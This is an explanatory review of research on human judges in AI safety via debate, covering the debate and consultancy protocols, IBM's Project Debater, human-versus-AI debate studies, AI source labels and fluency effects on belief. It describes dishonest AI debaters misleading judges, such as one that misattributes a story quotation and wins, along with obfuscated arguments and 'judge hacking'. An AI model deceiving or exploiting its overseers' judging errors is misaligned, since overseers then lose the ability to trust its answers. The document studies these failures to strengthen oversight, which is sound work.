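# How third-party judges evaluate arguments from humans and from AI systems

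## What is a third-party judge, and why does AI oversight need one?

A third-party judge, or observer, is a person who reads or hears an exchange between two sides without taking part and then gives a verdict, as a juror does. AI safety researchers study such judges because one proposal for supervising very capable AI systems has two systems argue for opposing answers and a human choose between them. The proposal works only if verdicts depend on the evidence. They may also depend on presentation cues, which are features of an argument other than its evidence and logic, such as polish, length, confidence or the appearance of having sources.

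*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript that shows how hard judging can be. A human judge had to decide what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier, in a science-fiction story the judge had never read. Two AI debaters had the full text. One argued that Paul was looking for a source of protein, the other that he was scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists, and each quoted a real line of dialogue. In the story, two visitors from other planets are comparing jobs. Paul says the protein line and the narrator says the tourist line, but the second debater attributed the tourist line to Paul. The first debater objected twice, but each time it only repeated the protein quotation, which didn't show who had said the tourist line. The next line of the story, in which Paul frowns at the tourist business,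 would have settled the question. The judge complained that no verified text named the speaker, but leaned towards the tourist answer because the software had highlighted the quotation as genuine, and wrongly chose it with 55% confidence.

### Judges, persuadees and debaters

The judge in that case differs from both a debater, who has an answer to defend and wants to win, and a persuadee, who takes part in a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. Much of the strongest evidence on how AI systems change minds comes from studies of persuadees, in which people state an opinion, talk with a chatbot, and state their opinion again. Those results may not predict how judges respond, because the two situations differ in several ways.

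A judge hears both sides, so an opponent may object to a misleading claim before the verdict. Someone being persuaded directly has to think of the objection alone, and also tends to arrive with an opinion and argue back. Many judges have no prior opinion to defend. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about fictional stories, and in 91% of its debates the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

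Studies also differ in how they reward judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid people $4.50 to judge a debate about a detective story and another 50 cents if they named the real culprit. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour whatever the result, but ranked them on a leaderboard by the score log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving rounds aside, a judge who gave the correct answer 90% scored −0.15, one who stayed at 50% scored −1, and one who was confidently wrong, giving it only 10%, scored −3.3.

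Judges may not be harder to fool than persuadees. Hearing two sides may expose a bad argument, or it may leave a judge to choose between two plausible stories by their presentation alone, as in Tangier. Human overseers also won't always start out neutral. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Results from persuadees therefore suggest hypotheses about judges, which still need to be tested.

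### Three ways to score an exchange

Some studies of argument record who won, and others measure attitude shift, the change in a person's stated agreement with a claim, whether or not the claim is true. When a question has a known answer, researchers can also report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick that answer.

In this invented example, 100 observers read each of two debates on a factual question. Before and after reading, they rate their agreement with the false answer from 0 to 100. They then say who argued better and which answer is right.

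| Invented debate | Observers who say the dishonest debater argued better | Average agreement with the false answer | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth liar against clumsy truth-teller | 80 of 100 | 30 before, 35 after | 70% |
| Popular myth against a good rebuttal | 25 of 100 | 90 before, 60 after | 35% |

The smooth liar easily wins on performance but barely changes the audience's opinion. The good rebuttal also wins, and it moves opinion by 30 points, but about two-thirds of its audience still leave with the wrong answer. A researcher who recorded only attitude shift would count the second debate as the greater success for the truth, even though it would be the failure if judged on accuracy alone.

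In most AI debate experiments the judge picks an answer, so a win for the dishonest side in a single debate is a wrong verdict. But when we compare debaters, a high win rate doesn't imply an accurate judge. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of verdicts in its favor, averaged over both answers it might have to defend. If a strong debater beats a weak one 90% of the time, whichever answer it defends, its win rate is 90% but judge accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

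### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that a person can demonstrate to an AI system from tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, relies on this ability to recognise success, since people compare outputs and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. It fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant for tasks that people could not check unaided. The paper proposed that a second system, as capable as the first, should look for the flaw and a human should decide whether it had found one.

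Their game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to reward the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training adjusts the agents to win more often.

In this original version, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving the correct one to an "honest" debater and the incorrect one to a "dishonest" debater. Irving and colleagues did this in their own experiments, reasoning that if the honest debater beats every liar, an agent trained to play well would learn to be honest. These experiments force one side to lie, whereas the original game is supposed to make lying a losing strategy, so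 that eventually neither side does it.

The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards the system can stop at step 2 and just answer. Because human time is expensive, Irving and his co-authors expected a second model, trained to imitate human verdicts, to judge most of the debates. A judge's habits, good or bad, would thus shape a system's behaviour well beyond the debates the judge had read.

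"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge never sees the hundreds of other considerations. If both agents are strong, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the one exchange the judge sees is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

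The mathematical version replaces the human with a fast, reliable checking procedure *H*. Working alone, *H* can settle only problems that are easy to compute (the class P). If one agent may offer an argument *x* for *H* to check, *H* can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check (NP). If an opponent may then reply, the first agent wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning there is an argument *x* about question *q* that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

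A judge can catch a false count of prime numbers without being able to do the whole count. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below about a million, and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong half. Alice splits that half and Bob points again. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and it assumes that both players play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step.

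### The premise about lies

With human judges, the scheme depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The idea is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one point where it fails. Another transcript that Khan and colleagues published shows this working. The dishonest debater quoted a boy's explanation of isotopes as proof that he had taught his friend about them on a hike. The honest debater replied that the explanation came at dinner, after the hike, and quoted the friend's mother asking for it. The judge chose correctly, with 85% confidence.

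In the Tangier debate, the honest debater also identified the lie but lost, having missed the refutation available in the text. Khan and colleagues report that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of wrong verdicts in their debates. Better debaters might fix that, but other threats to the premise would remain. One is the obfuscated argument, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe as containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Another is belief bias in the judge, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge believes, Bob's correction may fail however sound it is. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the premise holds beyond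 easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Consultancy and information asymmetry

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers can compare debate with consultancy, a method introduced by Michael and colleagues. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Because only one side argues, this judge is not strictly a third party and is closer to someone being persuaded, though one who knows the adviser may be wrong. The design imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, where people who cannot tell true answers from plausible ones reward a system for sounding right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is harsh, since a real assistant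 may well be right more than half the time. A win over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent protects judges from an adviser who is often dishonest, but it is weaker evidence that debate beats an ordinary, mostly accurate chatbot.

Researchers also need debaters who outclass the judge, which was difficult to arrange in 2018, when AI systems were worse than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge instead of greater ability. In this setup, called information asymmetry, the debaters see a source that the judge cannot, and can reveal only a limited amount of it. Irving and colleagues' first test used a computer program as the judge, so the results are not direct evidence about human judges. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest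 and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if not.

Later experiments used a story instead of an image. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the quotations in one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average text. This setup gives researchers most of what they need, which is a question with a known answer and a judge who hasn't read the story. But the debaters' only advantage over the judge is that they have read it. Khan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since future systems may also reason better than their judges.

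### An empirical question about people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine-learning research could not settle whether people are good enough judges, because the uncertainty is about human psychology. They pictured debate as an amplifier. Biased judges who are willing to adjust when someone exposes their bias would reach better verdicts than they could alone, while judges who welcome whatever confirms their bias would teach the debaters to supply more of it. Debate would then help above some threshold of judging ability and do harm below it, and nobody knew which side people were on. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and allowed that it might differ from question to question.

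AI systems of the time could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false one must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The experiment should also avoid "tells", or signs that give away a human liar. For example, a judge who gives each debater fifteen seconds to list details of a hidden picture will probably catch a human liar, who cannot invent details that fast, but the same test may not work against a machine. The debaters must also be good at lying, because if honesty beats only clumsy liars, the result is weak evidence about a system trained over many games to win.

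Irving and Askell's informal trials showed that a judge can reach the wrong verdict without being cleverly deceived. In a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realise this, so never corrected the mistake. The organisers let judges ask questions during a later debate, and every judge identified the honest side. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they bear on what Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out: how well untrained people judge, whether training or teamwork improves their judgment, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another.

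Researchers have since run many such experiments, with mixed results. In an early study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), debate did not help readers at all, but it did help in later experiments with hidden texts. The question has become more pressing as developers begin to train systems on debate verdicts, which makes judge hacking possible, where a system wins by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate, and their assumptions still include reliable human verdicts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the point to other oversight methods that break a hard task into smaller ones. These methods depend on one person being able to judge each piece clearly and correctly, but even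 experts are likely to disagree on some pieces. Splitting the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true for AI safety research itself is an open question.

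## Whom do observers favour when a human argues against an AI?

People have judged live debates between humans and AI systems since at least 2018. They tend to credit the AI with good material but do not reliably name it the winner. Most of the people in these studies were observers. The exceptions are mainly experiments on labels, in which researchers told people that a message came from an AI or that their chat partner was one, then measured how far they changed their own minds. Nearly all the topics were matters of opinion, so the results show whom people favoured but cannot show how accurately they judged.

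### Project Debater on stage

In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to hold a spoken debate with a human champion. It came before today's chatbots and worked quite differently. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes its four main parts. The first searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence about the motion and sorted them by side. The second held arguments, written or edited by people, that recur across many debates, such as that a ban creates a black market. The third listed claims the opponent might make and answered those it detected in the opponent's speech. The fourth cut repetition and arranged the remaining material into a speech.

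In June 2018, IBM showed the system to a small audience in San Francisco in two debates against Israeli champions. Noa Ovadia opposed government subsidies for space exploration, and Dan Zafrir opposed wider use of telemedicine. Reed (2018), in *IBM's debating computer*, describes a crowded room of about 50 journalists in which he was the only invited academic. According to Cutter Consortium, the audience also included many IBM researchers, who were probably not neutral.

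The audience preferred both humans on delivery, though The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely* reports only a slim margin for Zafrir. In both debates, listeners said the machine had enriched their knowledge more, a result that IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* also reports for the space debate. BBC News' *IBM's machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans* likewise reports that the audience rated the humans higher on delivery and the machine higher on substance.

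Press reports disagreed about who had won. Cutter Consortium gives the space debate to Ovadia and the telemedicine debate to Project Debater, while the Jerusalem Post's headline says the humans won the event. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* says the machine won one debate and almost tied the other. There were several polls and no agreed way to combine them, so each outlet could more or less choose its own winner. At least nine listeners moved to the machine's side on telemedicine, a lot for a room that size, but the room was full of reporters and IBM staff at a product demonstration, so it was a poor sample of any wider population.

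A larger test followed on 11 February 2019, again in San Francisco. Harish Natarajan, a former European champion and world finalist, argued against subsidising preschool, and Project Debater argued for it. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. Estimates of the audience size range from 700 to 800, and Government Technology reports that 416 people voted both before and after the debate. The side that gained more votes would win.

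Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported the subsidies and 13% opposed them. Synced (2019) reports that opposition rose to 30% afterwards and that Natarajan, who argued against the subsidies, won. VentureBeat (2019) called the contest a draw at changing minds because 17% of the people on each side had switched. Both 17% figures more likely describe a single 17-point swing from support to opposition, because if 17% of each side had switched, opposition would have risen only to about 24%.

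According to Synced, nearly 60% of the same audience said the machine had enriched their knowledge, and about 20% said so of Natarajan. Fortune (2019) reports the same pattern. Government Technology reports the reverse, but this is probably an error, because the same sentence describes the more informative speaker as the one arguing for subsidies, which was the machine's side.

Listeners could, without contradiction, learn more from Project Debater and still move towards Natarajan's side. Project Debater cited research on the benefits of preschool for poverty, schooling and crime. Natarajan argued that preschool subsidies were largely a handout to the middle class, and that the money would help disadvantaged people more if the government spent it elsewhere. A listener could accept every study the machine cited and still vote with him. The system was also not built to spend much time on its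 opponent's case. Across the 78 motions that Slonim and colleagues later analysed, rebuttals and the lines introducing them made up about 14% of its words, while material from newspapers made up 42%. Slonim said after the debate that the system found relevant points but lacked Natarajan's rhetorical skill.

The vote is weak evidence of the speakers' skill, though, because it also depends on the sides they had to defend. Slonim and colleagues point out that the machine could win over at most the 21% of the audience who did not already support its side, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. People who mostly favour a policy may also know the case for it already, which would leave any competent opponent with more to tell them. A fairer test would repeat the debate with the sides swapped, or put a champion human debater in the machine's place before a similar audience.

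### Ratings without names

Everyone in the 2019 audience knew which speaker was the machine, so some of them may have marked it down, or up. Slonim and colleagues hid the source of each speech when they had annotators read opening speeches on 78 motions, up to nine per motion and in random order. For each motion, one speech was by Project Debater and two were by human expert debaters. The others came from simpler automatic methods, including a version of the early language model GPT-2, or were strung together from arguments that people had written or checked. Fifteen annotators per speech imagined themselves in a debate audience and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

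Project Debater scored higher than every simpler method and slightly lower than the human experts. The gap between it and the experts was statistically significant, so stage presence and prejudice against a machine do not fully explain the humans' advantage. But the annotators rated speeches one at a time, before any opponent had replied, and did not have to choose a winner.

Another test came closer to a debate. Twenty annotators read a supporting speech, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second supporting speech meant as a reply. They rated whether the supporting speaker had given a "decent performance". Project Debater averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. Again, the annotators did not compare Project Debater with its human opponent, and the systems it beat were deliberately weak. One used a second speech from a debate on a different topic.

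On a separate set of 36 motions, the system's best-rated debates averaged 1,496 words and its worst-rated 793. Readers may have been rewarding length, but the system produced both more text and fewer serious mistakes on topics that newspapers had covered well. When coverage was thin, it sometimes strayed far off topic, as when it discussed livestock in a debate on artificial insemination.

Since then, language models that compose their own arguments have replaced systems that assemble them from newspapers. In 2023 the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments still rated AI debaters poorly, but later systems have been more persuasive than champion debaters. Project Debater's narrow loss to human experts is therefore mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that audiences could rate its content highly without giving it the win.

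### Fifty-one debates, argument by argument

The same pattern appears in more detail in a set of 51 written debates collected for *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025). In 38 of them, a person who was not a professional debater argued with an AI system about a topic of the person's choice, ranging from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalise cannabis. Ten people faced ordinary ChatGPT. The other 28 faced GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, with a formal dialogue model, a set of rules for how to debate. At every turn, the system had to write an assessment of the opponent's position and strategy, then choose a move, such as asking for a justification or pointing out a contradiction. It had to concede if it ran out of arguments. The remaining 13 debates were between two AI systems.

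Five professional annotators read all the transcripts. They did not learn that some players were AI systems until they had finished. For each argument they identified, they assessed whether it gave reasons, whether those reasons were consistent, relevant and supportive, how convincing it was, and whether it dealt with counterarguments. They also scored its strength from −2 to 2. Finally, they named a winner or declared a draw.

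The annotators agreed closely on the arguments' grades but much less on who had won. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was 0.86 for the grades and 0.41 for the winner. In 27% of cases, excluding draws, the winner they chose was not the player with more points from their own grades.

Adding up points gives every argument the same weight, but a reader may decide the whole debate on a single exchange, and two readers may pick different exchanges. Such disagreement is a problem for oversight by debate, which relies on the overall verdict rather than on scores for individual arguments. Unlike the question of whether cats are better than dogs, some questions have a correct answer, and readers may disagree less on those because they are all trying to find it.

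The AI systems did better on individual arguments. In the debates with a human player, annotators graded 51% of the AI's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the human's. From the paper's wording, this seems to be the second-highest of the five grades. Yet annotators picked the two players as winners about equally often. The first player, who was the human in every debate that included one, won 39% of the time and the second player won 37%. The rest were draws.

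The paper's more detailed figures contradict each other. In its main results, humans won 30% of the debates against ChatGPT and 44% of those against the rule-following system. In a later section on the effect of the rules, the figures are 50% and 29%. The later figures correspond to whole numbers of debates (5 out of 10 and 8 out of 28), while no whole number out of 28 gives 44%. The paper's discussion cites a 14-point gap, which matches the main results, but describes it as agreeing with the participants' view that ChatGPT was easier to beat, which only the later figures support.

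We can't reconcile these numbers from the paper alone, or tell whether the debating rules made the AI harder to beat. But under either version of the numbers, humans won between 34% and 40% of their debates against the two AI systems combined. About a quarter of debates were drawn, so neither side was far ahead.

The human players in these debates were amateurs who had volunteered for £5 and had to type their replies on the spot. The AI wrote better arguments than they did but won only about as many verdicts as it lost, so the results don't show that it would do as well against a skilled human.

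### Experienced debaters as judges

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, used better debaters and better-qualified judges. For each of 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates, they compared the transcript of a human debate with AI-generated debates that had the same number of turns and roughly the same length. The AI debates came from four general-purpose models and R-Debater, a system designed for debating.

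The judges were 120 current and former members of university debate teams, with an average of 3.8 years' experience, and 87 had judged debates before. All the judges rated transcripts from 1 to 7 without knowing the source. The researchers were mainly interested in how debaters appeal to values such as dignity, freedom or security, so they also asked how clearly each debate expressed its values and how well it kept to a few central ones.

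| Who produced the debate | Overall quality | Clarity of values | Focus on central values | Resemblance to human debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 6.08 | 5.77 | 5.91 | 6.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.92 | 6.01 | 5.47 | 5.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.85 | 5.93 | 5.39 | 4.88 |
| R-Debater | 5.42 | 5.61 | 5.26 | 5.36 |
| Claude-3.6 Sonnet | 5.32 | 5.51 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.63 | 4.96 | 4.69 | 3.91 |

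The humans scored highest on overall quality, but only 0.16 points ahead of GPT-5.4. That lead is about a third of the standard deviation in the ratings, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The gap between the best and worst AI systems was eight times as large, so whether observers prefer humans to AI depends heavily on which AI system is arguing. Stronger models than these are now available.

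The AI debates lost most clearly on focus. The judges also compared pairs of debates on the same topic and chose the one that kept better to its central values. They picked the human debate in 74% of the comparisons that included one, and the GPT-5.4 debate in 54% of the comparisons that included one. In the paper's example, a debate on whether love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers kept returning to dignity and human connection, while R-Debater moved through care, pleasure, achievement, security and personal freedom, with a reasonable argument for each.

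This may help explain why the AI systems in de Wynter and Yuan's debates did better on individual points than on overall verdicts. A debater who makes many good but separate arguments can do well when annotators grade each one, and less well when someone judges the case as a whole. This is only a guess, since the annotators in that study did not rate focus. A judge who rewards focus may also prefer a neat story to an accurate answer with many parts.

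The 2026 study also provides limited evidence about contests between humans and AIs, because the speakers in each transcript were either all human or all AI. Although the researchers hid the source, the judges may have guessed it from the style, since they rated the human debates as by far the most like human debates. If debaters tend to prefer their own kind of debating, that could explain a gap as small as 0.16 points.

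### When listeners know who is speaking

De Wynter and Yuan also tested how observers judge debates when they know an AI is involved. They turned their debates into audio, using two similar male voices, so that well-formed written prose would not give the AI an advantage. Of the fifteen new listeners, five knew nothing about AI involvement, five knew that one or both speakers were AI but not which, and five knew exactly which speakers were AI. After each debate, the listeners named a winner and reported whether their view of the topic had changed completely, slightly or not at all.

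Listeners who did not know that an AI might be speaking reported a change 62% of the time, compared with 34.1% for those who knew one might be and 34.9% for those who knew which speaker was the AI. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the AI systems were about twice as persuasive when listeners were not told about them.

Fifteen people provide weak evidence for that conclusion. Each group had only five listeners, so replacing one who never reports a change with one who always does would raise the group's figure by 20 points. Two unusually agreeable listeners could produce the whole difference. Playing more debates to the same five people would not solve this.

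The 62% counts any change of view, including changes towards the human speaker, and in some of the debates both speakers were AI systems, so it also doesn't measure persuasion by AI. The result could mean that people resist an AI's arguments once they know about the AI, but it fits equally well with the idea that a warning about AI puts people on their guard against everyone in the debate.

Listeners' comments partly support the paper's reading. Those in the unaware group often described the AI player as better prepared or more knowledgeable. Listeners who had heard about AI also gave it credit for facts, but they were quicker to complain, and one thought it "sounds like he is quoting a politician". Some listeners in every group chose whichever side they already agreed with.

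The paper also argues that knowing about AI affected the choice of winner, even though listeners mostly denied it. It cites the weak agreement on winners (kappa of 0.37) between the group given a general warning and the group that knew which speaker was AI. But the five professional annotators, who all worked under the same conditions, agreed only slightly more with each other (0.41). Low agreement on winners seems normal for these debates, whatever the judges know.

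In an average debate, about 7 of the 15 listeners reported a change of view, a much larger share than among the human players. The paper reports 3% for players who debated ChatGPT and 11% for those who debated the rule-following system, although 3% is not a possible share of ten people. The players had chosen topics on which they held strong opinions, and that alone may have made them harder to persuade. Still, the gap is another reason not to assume that observers react in the same way as the people being persuaded.

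### What a label changes

Larger experiments on labels have found different results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though almost everyone who saw one believed it. These readers saw only one side, so they were not third-party judges, and they were not in a conversation either.

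In *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics, But Humans Dislike AI Authors*, Palmer and Spirling (2023) asked people to compare human and AI arguments about American politics. Judges who did not know the source found the AI's arguments at least as convincing, but those who knew it preferred the human ones.

In conversation, an AI label can even increase persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. People argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI, and they changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI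 as harder to persuade than a person. Many explained that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. People apparently saw little point in arguing with an AI, so they put less effort into defending their own view.

An AI label lowered persuasion in one experiment, raised it in another and made no difference in a third. In a fourth, it made judges prefer the human. These results can all be true because the experiments gave participants different tasks.

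Source labels are more likely to affect a reader's choice between two arguments than how much an argument changes their mind about a policy. Suppose a reader would score an AI's argument at 71 out of 100 and a human's at 70, but lowers the AI's score by three points on learning the source. The reader now prefers the human's argument by 70 to 68, but still thinks almost as well of the AI's argument as before, and it may have changed their opinion of the policy just as much. A mild preference for human authors could therefore produce Palmer and Spirling's result without showing up in an experiment like that of Gallegos and colleagues.

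Tomaino's effect depends on people having someone to argue with. If they give up arguing because they believe an AI won't change its mind, they don't produce the counterarguments they otherwise would have. The AI label can remove fewer counterarguments for someone reading a single message, who has no partner to answer, or for someone observing a debate, who still hears the other speaker's counterarguments. Observers might also object silently, but believing that an AI won't change its mind gives them no reason to stop, because they were never trying to persuade it.

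Listeners in the audio experiment, who were observers, reported fewer changes of view when they knew AI was involved, which is the opposite of what Tomaino found among persuadees. The difference in roles might explain this. But Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect with a sample about a hundred times the size, so the audio experiment's drop from 62% to 34% probably overstates any effect. A convincing test would play the same human-against-AI debates to several hundred observers, with the true labels for some and swapped labels for others. It would record both the verdict and the change in opinion, since a label could easily affect one and not the other.

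When debate is used to oversee AI, both debaters are AI systems, so a judge's general preference for human speakers cannot favour either one. It might make the judge slower to believe both, which would give some protection against the dishonest debater but also make it harder for the honest one to persuade the judge.

Consultancy is more exposed to the effect Tomaino describes, because its judge is in much the same position as someone being persuaded. If people press an AI adviser less hard than a human one, experiments with human advisers will make consultancy look safer than it would be with AI advisers. But the effect may not carry over, because these judges are forewarned and mostly start out neutral.

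## Does polished or technical wording sway a judge?

Wording can sway a judge, but the direct evidence comes from one experiment. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates in which one side argued in a style meant to exploit a common bias. The judges favoured that side slightly more often, whether or not it was right. In most other research on wording and belief, people rated single sentences for truth, with nobody trying to persuade them and no opponent to object. Those studies help explain why wording might matter, but two well-known effects shrank or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments.

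### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. Clear print and repetition both increase it. The leading explanation of its effect on belief is that people mistake this ease for a sign that a statement is true (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*).

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when the text is easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Blue and red text stood out clearly, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. The difference was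 small, about 0.13 standard deviations, but the colour gave no evidence of whether a statement was true. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process will probably make it seem truer.

Trusting a statement because it is easy to read can be reasonable, since true statements are often more familiar. Osorno is in only one country, so people are more likely to have seen it placed there than in any of the nearly two hundred others. The experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) started from the idea that people learn this link between ease and truth from experience. In one, participants went through a learning phase in which the link was reversed, and afterwards they were more likely to judge easy statements false. In another, participants learned the reversed link from colour contrast, then also applied it to statements that were easy to read because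 they had seen them before.

Rhyme, which a debater might use, can make a claim seem more accurate. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) gave 60 students 30 unfamiliar sayings. Some kept their original rhyme, such as "Woes unite foes", and others had a synonym that broke it, such as "Woes unite enemies". The students rated how accurately the sayings described human behaviour on a scale from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions scored 6.38, and the two sets of non-rhyming versions scored 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions about equally easy to understand, so clarity doesn't seem to explain the difference. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that people who lack better evidence treat a pleasing sentence as a true one.

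In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly* (2000), all 60 students said no when asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate, but rhyme still made sayings seem more accurate. A judge who sincerely denies being influenced by style may therefore still be influenced by it. The effect shrank when researchers cautioned participants to separate a saying's wording from its meaning.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also mention O.J. Simpson's murder trial, in which the defence lawyer Johnnie Cochran told jurors, in rhyme, to acquit if the gloves didn't fit. The jurors had a great deal of other evidence to consider, and nobody knows whether the rhyme changed any votes.

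### Smaller effects on a second look

In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is worded concretely. For example, the false statement "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than a version in which the play "is by" Dickens. The average difference was 0.48 standard deviations, but only 46 people took part. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated the experiment twice, each time with about five times as many people and a plan registered in advance. They found differences of 0.08 standard deviations in classrooms and 0.11 online, neither clearly above zero.

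The colour effect also failed to appear in two online experiments by Aktepe and Heck (2025), reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. People read high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them any truer. Their faster reading shows that the contrast made the text easier to process, so a failure to change fluency can't explain the result. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with earlier studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

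Repetition has much better support. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) compares it with colour, concrete wording and rhyme, and calls its effects the strongest and most robust. Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. The effect persists when researchers pay people to be accurate and when people already know the relevant facts, though it is unreliable for extremely implausible statements.

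These experiments compare a repeated statement with a new one. In a debate, both sides usually repeat their main points, so repetition should help a side only if that side repeats itself more than its opponent does. Repetition doesn't guarantee a win, since the honest debater in the Tangier debate kept repeating its quotation and lost.

Zhang and Schwarz (2020) concluded that people accept new claims more readily when the claims contain familiar phrases. Language models learn to write by predicting which words usually follow others, so they may produce such phrases without any intention to persuade.

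### When every text is polished

Before chatbots, clean prose usually took some care and education. Readers could treat spelling mistakes and muddled paragraphs as a warning about the writer, and sometimes about the facts. A language model writes grammatical, orderly text by default, even when it is wrong, so its readers don't get that warning.

Suppose half of all writers are careful with facts. Careful writers produce clean text 90% of the time and careless writers 30% of the time. A reader who sees a clean text can be 75% confident that a careful person wrote it. Now suppose everyone writes with a chatbot, and 95% of texts are clean whether the writer is careful or careless. A clean text is no longer evidence of care, and the reader's confidence should fall to 50%.

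Readers who haven't adjusted will still feel 75% confident. *Reversing the Truth Effect* gives some evidence that people can adjust, but its participants had a learning phase that showed them how fluency related to truth. People who ask a chatbot about subjects they can't check seldom find out which answers were false. This argument applies older experiments to AI prose, which they did not test.

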